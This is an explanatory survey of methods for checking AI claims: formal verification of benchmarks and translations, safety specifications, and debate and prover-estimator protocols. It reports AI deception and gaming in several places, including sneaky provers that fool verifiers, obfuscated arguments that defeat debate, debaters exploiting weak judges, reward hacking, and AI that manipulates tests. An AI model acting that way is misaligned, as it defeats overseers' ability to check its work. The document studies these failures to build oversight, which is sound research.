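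Errors in the benchmarks can also make a prover look worse than it is. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 miniF2F problems that were unprovable as written because of mistakes such as missing brackets. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists 398 machine-checkable defects across five benchmarks, including false statements and theorems that hold trivially.

Newer models translate problems into Lean more accurately. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses problems with exactly one right answer. If a prover can prove the Lean version with two different answers, the translation must be wrong. This test flagged 1.8% of problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated, and 5.4% of statements from smaller open models. These are minimum error rates, because the test misses other kinds of mistake.

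Translation errors are especially common where the original reasoning is wrong. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts compared students' proof steps with an AI system's Lean translations and judged 2% of the translations of correct steps unfaithful, but 18% of the translations of incorrect ones. The system often repaired the student's mistake. For example, a student might multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match, which Lean rejects, so the system would translate a corrected step instead. A research agent that formalizes its own flawed argument could do the same and end up with a valid proof of something else.

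Automatic checks on translations don't yet solve this. The check in *FaithSieve* (2026) accepted 105 of 115 faithful statements, but also 13 of the 20 that experts had judged unfaithful. Translation errors seem to be mostly accidental so far. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and found no evidence that they systematically distorted the translation to make the proof easier. However, both models are old by now, and cheating would have gained them little.

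### Can anyone specify safety?

Some researchers want to prove much more than test scores. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Each guarantee would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification, or calculate an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

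The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system with a proof of safety over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

An error rate of 0.1% per step sounds small, but over 1,000 steps the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 37%.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every situation. Engineers routinely write limited specifications, for example to keep robots from colliding with things. A specification for "harmful advice" is much harder to write, because people disagree about borderline cases and the effects of advice depend on facts about the world. Replacing harm with something easier to measure is risky, since a capable AI may score well on the measure while doing harm. Dalrymple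 and colleagues expect AI to help by suggesting specifications, criticizing them and finding cases where two candidates conflict. They also list useful guarantees that don't need a complex specification, such as a proof that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon get strong guarantees about the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

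For DNA, Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the whole body over years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof.

One reply to Dickson's post objects that Dickson attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. They had suggested blocking certain pathogens, not proving that arbitrary DNA is harmless. The objection seems fair, and it shows how much depends on the specification. A program can easily check whether an order matches a list of known pathogens, but the list can't stop a dangerous sequence that isn't on it, and nobody has a program that decides whether a sequence is harmless.

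*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to build formally verified software, but argues that this is no substitute for work on AI safety.

Unlike claims about DNA synthesis or Mars landings, claims about weights, code, logs and test answers don't need a model of the physical world, because these things are already digital. The difficulty of modelling the world returns when someone claims that an AI model will behave well after release. Dickson also predicted that AI would help much more with finding proofs than with modelling and specification. The verification of VEIL fits that prediction, because people spent more time on the theorem statements than on the proofs.

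### Which alignment research can people check?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they also have to interpret experiments or check mathematics, which they have a good record of doing. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and disagreements often last for generations.

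Succinct proofs are best suited to research that aims to improve a metric. In normal science, they can confirm that an experiment produced certain data, but scientists still have to interpret the data. Succinct proofs add almost nothing to conceptual research.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that people can test by experiment, such as the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in other ways. Carlsmith worries more about work such as identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy. When people can't judge an output directly, they can study the process that produced it. For example, they could train an AI on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2, which they can still mark. Success would be some evidence that its answers are also correct at difficulty 3, which they can't mark. An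 AI that deliberately manipulated the tests could defeat this approach.

A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue, but people have to judge alignment, and may do so wrongly.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, are more pessimistic than Carlsmith, even about AI agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Tasks that seem crisp often contain fuzzy decisions. For example, an agent that tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees. If the agent learned from human approval, its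 remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice.

They also point out that a safety assessment can be wrong even if every result in it is right. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten. But suppose all ten tests depend on the same assumption about how models work, and a dangerous model would pass every test if that assumption were false. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance of passing all ten is just over 10%, about a hundred times higher. Proving every test result would leave that risk unchanged, because the error is in how the assessment combines the results.

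In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like this. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an "aether", but abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because a company that wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

Chen and colleagues describe their experiments as safer to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a method works. That is true once the benchmark exists, but people chose the benchmarks and decided what counts as deception. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work that is harder to supervise. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

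## Can dialogue check claims that need human judgement?

No program can decide whether a model's answer is deceptive, but a person who reads it can usually form an opinion. A benchmark may contain thousands of answers, though, and a safety argument thousands of steps, which is too much for people to read. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep the structure of an interactive proof, where a weak verifier questions a strong prover, and have people answer the few small questions that no program can.

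### Two debaters and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The debaters follow one line of disagreement until they reach a point the judge can settle, rather than setting out every argument for and against.

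Suppose a company may release a model only if at most 90 of its 1,000 benchmark answers are deceptive. One debater, Alice, claims that exactly 90 are. The other, Bob, thinks there are 91, because Alice has wrongly passed answer 617. The rules make Alice give a count for each half of the list, and Bob picks the half he disputes:

| Answers in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
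|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 90 | 91 | 44 and 46 | 501 to 1,000 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 46 | 47 | 21 and 25 | 501 to 750 |
| 501 to 750 | 21 | 22 | 9 and 12 | 501 to 625 |
| 501 to 625 | 9 | 10 | 4 and 5 | 564 to 625 |

Alice's two counts must add up to the count she is defending, so if that count is false, at least one of the two must be false as well, much as in sum-check. After at most ten rounds, only answer 617 is left, and the judge reads it. A judge who read 100 answers at random would have had a 10% chance of seeing it. The example is adapted from one by Irving and colleagues in which the debaters count prime numbers.

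If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs can settle. The judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and the other, Bob, names one gate he says is wrong. For a circuit with a billion gates, the judge reads 30 bits to identify Bob's gate and three more for its output and two inputs.

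Real debaters won't play perfectly. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. Because human time is limited, they suggest training a model to predict the human verdict and using it to judge most of the debates.

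### Judgement as a black box

The usual single-prover proofs are simpler than debate, but they don't work when a computation depends on human judgement. Sum-check ends by evaluating a polynomial at a random point, which requires a formula. People can judge real answers, but there is nothing for them to judge at the extra points the polynomial adds. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an **oracle**, a black box that answers any question in one step, and points out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem no longer hold in general when a computation can consult an oracle.

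Adding a competing debater solves this problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the simplest version of their protocol:

1. Alice does the whole task and writes down every step. Where the task calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

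The protocol is **doubly efficient**. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is.

People often disagree, so the full protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

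This works well only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors in the predicted probabilities don't change it much. Suppose an argument needs all 200 of its judgements to come out "yes", and Alice puts each at 100% when the true figure is 99%. She claims the conclusion is certain, but its true probability is about 13%. Bob can challenge only one step, and the judge will struggle to tell 99% from 100%. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the 200, an error of one percentage point in each hardly matters.

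The protocol measures this sensitivity with a number *K*. If every judgement's probability changes by at most some amount, the conclusion's probability changes by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human answers needed is proportional to *K*² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but for *K* = 1 the published protocol still needs about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. The constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, but the protocol has to estimate a probability to within 1/600, which takes hundreds of thousands of answers in any case. In practice, a model of human judgement would have to supply nearly all of them.

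The result is also only as good as the raters. If most people would overlook a flaw in a study, an honest Alice has to predict that they will overlook it, and Bob can't win by pointing it out.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth. They show that a single prover is enough if the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, because the verifier can then spot-check the answers. If the conclusion can tolerate errors in 5% of them, the number of checks is proportional to 1/0.05, or 20, however many answers there are. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer can make a task this robust. But no single-prover method can work for every task, because some conclusions depend on every answer being right, and the verifier would then have to check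 them all. In the release example, where answer 617 decides the outcome, the company would still need an opponent like Bob.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can find the error in Alice's work because she writes out every step in a form that people can judge. For a hard problem, that may be impossible. Suppose an AI solves a problem in a million steps, each of which takes a million steps to explain to a person. The full explanation would have a trillion steps. A recursive debate would need only about two million, because Alice would write out her own steps and then explain only the one that Bob disputes.

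The recursive version has a serious weakness, however, because a debater can win with a false claim. Suppose *N* is the product of two primes so large that neither debater can find them, and Alice claims that *N* is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains one. Bob can run a quick test that shows *N* isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false, but he doesn't know which. He has to guess, and Alice then divides the range he picks in the same way. This repeats until one number is left, which almost certainly isn't a factor of *N*, so Alice wins.

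This is an **obfuscated argument**, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano say the judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form, so they don't think the prime number example itself would defeat debate. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, where, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. The debater chose a plausible subclaim that had about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer was wrong, argued that it supported the answer, and repeated the process. After enough rounds, the argument usually included several false assumptions, which made the wrong answer easy to defend.

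Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them had about 30 parts each with less than half of the argument written out, and a mistake in any of many parts could have ruined the whole argument. The honest debater could only say that an error was unlikely, while the dishonest one could say that there was probably one somewhere. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano consider this unreasonable.

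### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces **prover-estimator debate**, in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns points, and she earns more the further off Bob was. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

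Suppose Alice obfuscates by making ten subclaims, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same with that subclaim, his next estimate will probably be off by only one point. She gains almost nothing, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

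But a dishonest Bob could also cast doubt on a true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and can find a stable way to divide up the claim. A division is stable if small errors in the subclaims' probabilities have only a small effect on the main claim. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the majority stays the same even if up to a sixth of all studies are flawed.

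Stability also affects how many debates training requires. Suppose Alice divides each claim into three true subclaims and repeats this ten times. The number of debates required is proportional to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, if every claim needs all three of its subclaims, but only to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, if any two are enough.

If Alice can't find a stable division, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but the stability requirement rules out most mathematical proofs, where a single wrong step can invalidate the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest. Three researchers, who have since become co-authors, found and fixed an error in the original theorem's definition of stability. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

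The theorem shows that there is a Bob who can resist a dishonest Alice using computation "comparable" to hers, but the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 with three subclaims and about a billion with ten. The theorem also doesn't show how to find this Bob. The proof constructs him by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the correct answers, which nobody has in a real debate, so developers have to hope that ordinary training produces a similar Bob.

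The soundness of sum-check follows from algebra, whatever the prover does, but the soundness of a debate depends on whether people answer the small questions well and whether training has produced an opponent that exposes false claims.

The guarantee is also only an average over many questions. Alice does best by answering correctly almost all the time, but the guarantee does not rule out a rare lie.

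### Training provers and verifiers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt by OpenAI to train such players at scale, using models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role, and with wrong solutions when it played a "sneaky" one. The researchers alternated between training the two models.

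Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although the training had used only the small verifier's verdicts. However, people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, but that model's solutions were hard for people to check. Soundness here meant only that the verifier rarely accepted wrong solutions from the attacks the team tried.

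**Self-proving models**, which Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced in 2024, keep the stronger guarantee. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain that such a model gives an answer and then proves it to a verifier through an ordinary interactive proof. Suppose a model answers that 6 is the largest number that divides both 84 and 30. It could add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so it can't be larger than 6. Poor training might leave the model unable to prove some true answers, but it can't make the verifier accept a false one. The method works only for questions that already have a proof system, which excludes questions of human judgement.

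*Neural Interactive Proofs* replaces the handmade verifier with a trained one, so that small models can check larger ones on tasks for which nobody has written a verifier. However, the trained verifier may have weaknesses that its training never exposed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes recent experiments in which training through debate with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. It also cites a study that gives the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers intended.

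### Does debate help weaker judges?

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, which suggests part of the benefit came from quoting useful passages. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed this advantage by letting the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the judge's score improved when it heard from the critic as well as the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

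| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique gave almost all the benefit of the longer exchange. The tasks had known answers, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the results would apply to questions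 that need human judgement.

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the safety of "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve.

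Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. This inconsistency is a problem for plans to have models judge most debates in place of people.

The improvement in human judges' accuracy is encouraging, but 57.6% is only a little better than a coin toss. If every judge were right that often and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of about 115 people would be right 95% of the time. In the experiment, weighted voting in small groups raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But a larger group helps less if its members share the same misconception, and a skilled debater could learn which misconceptions are common.
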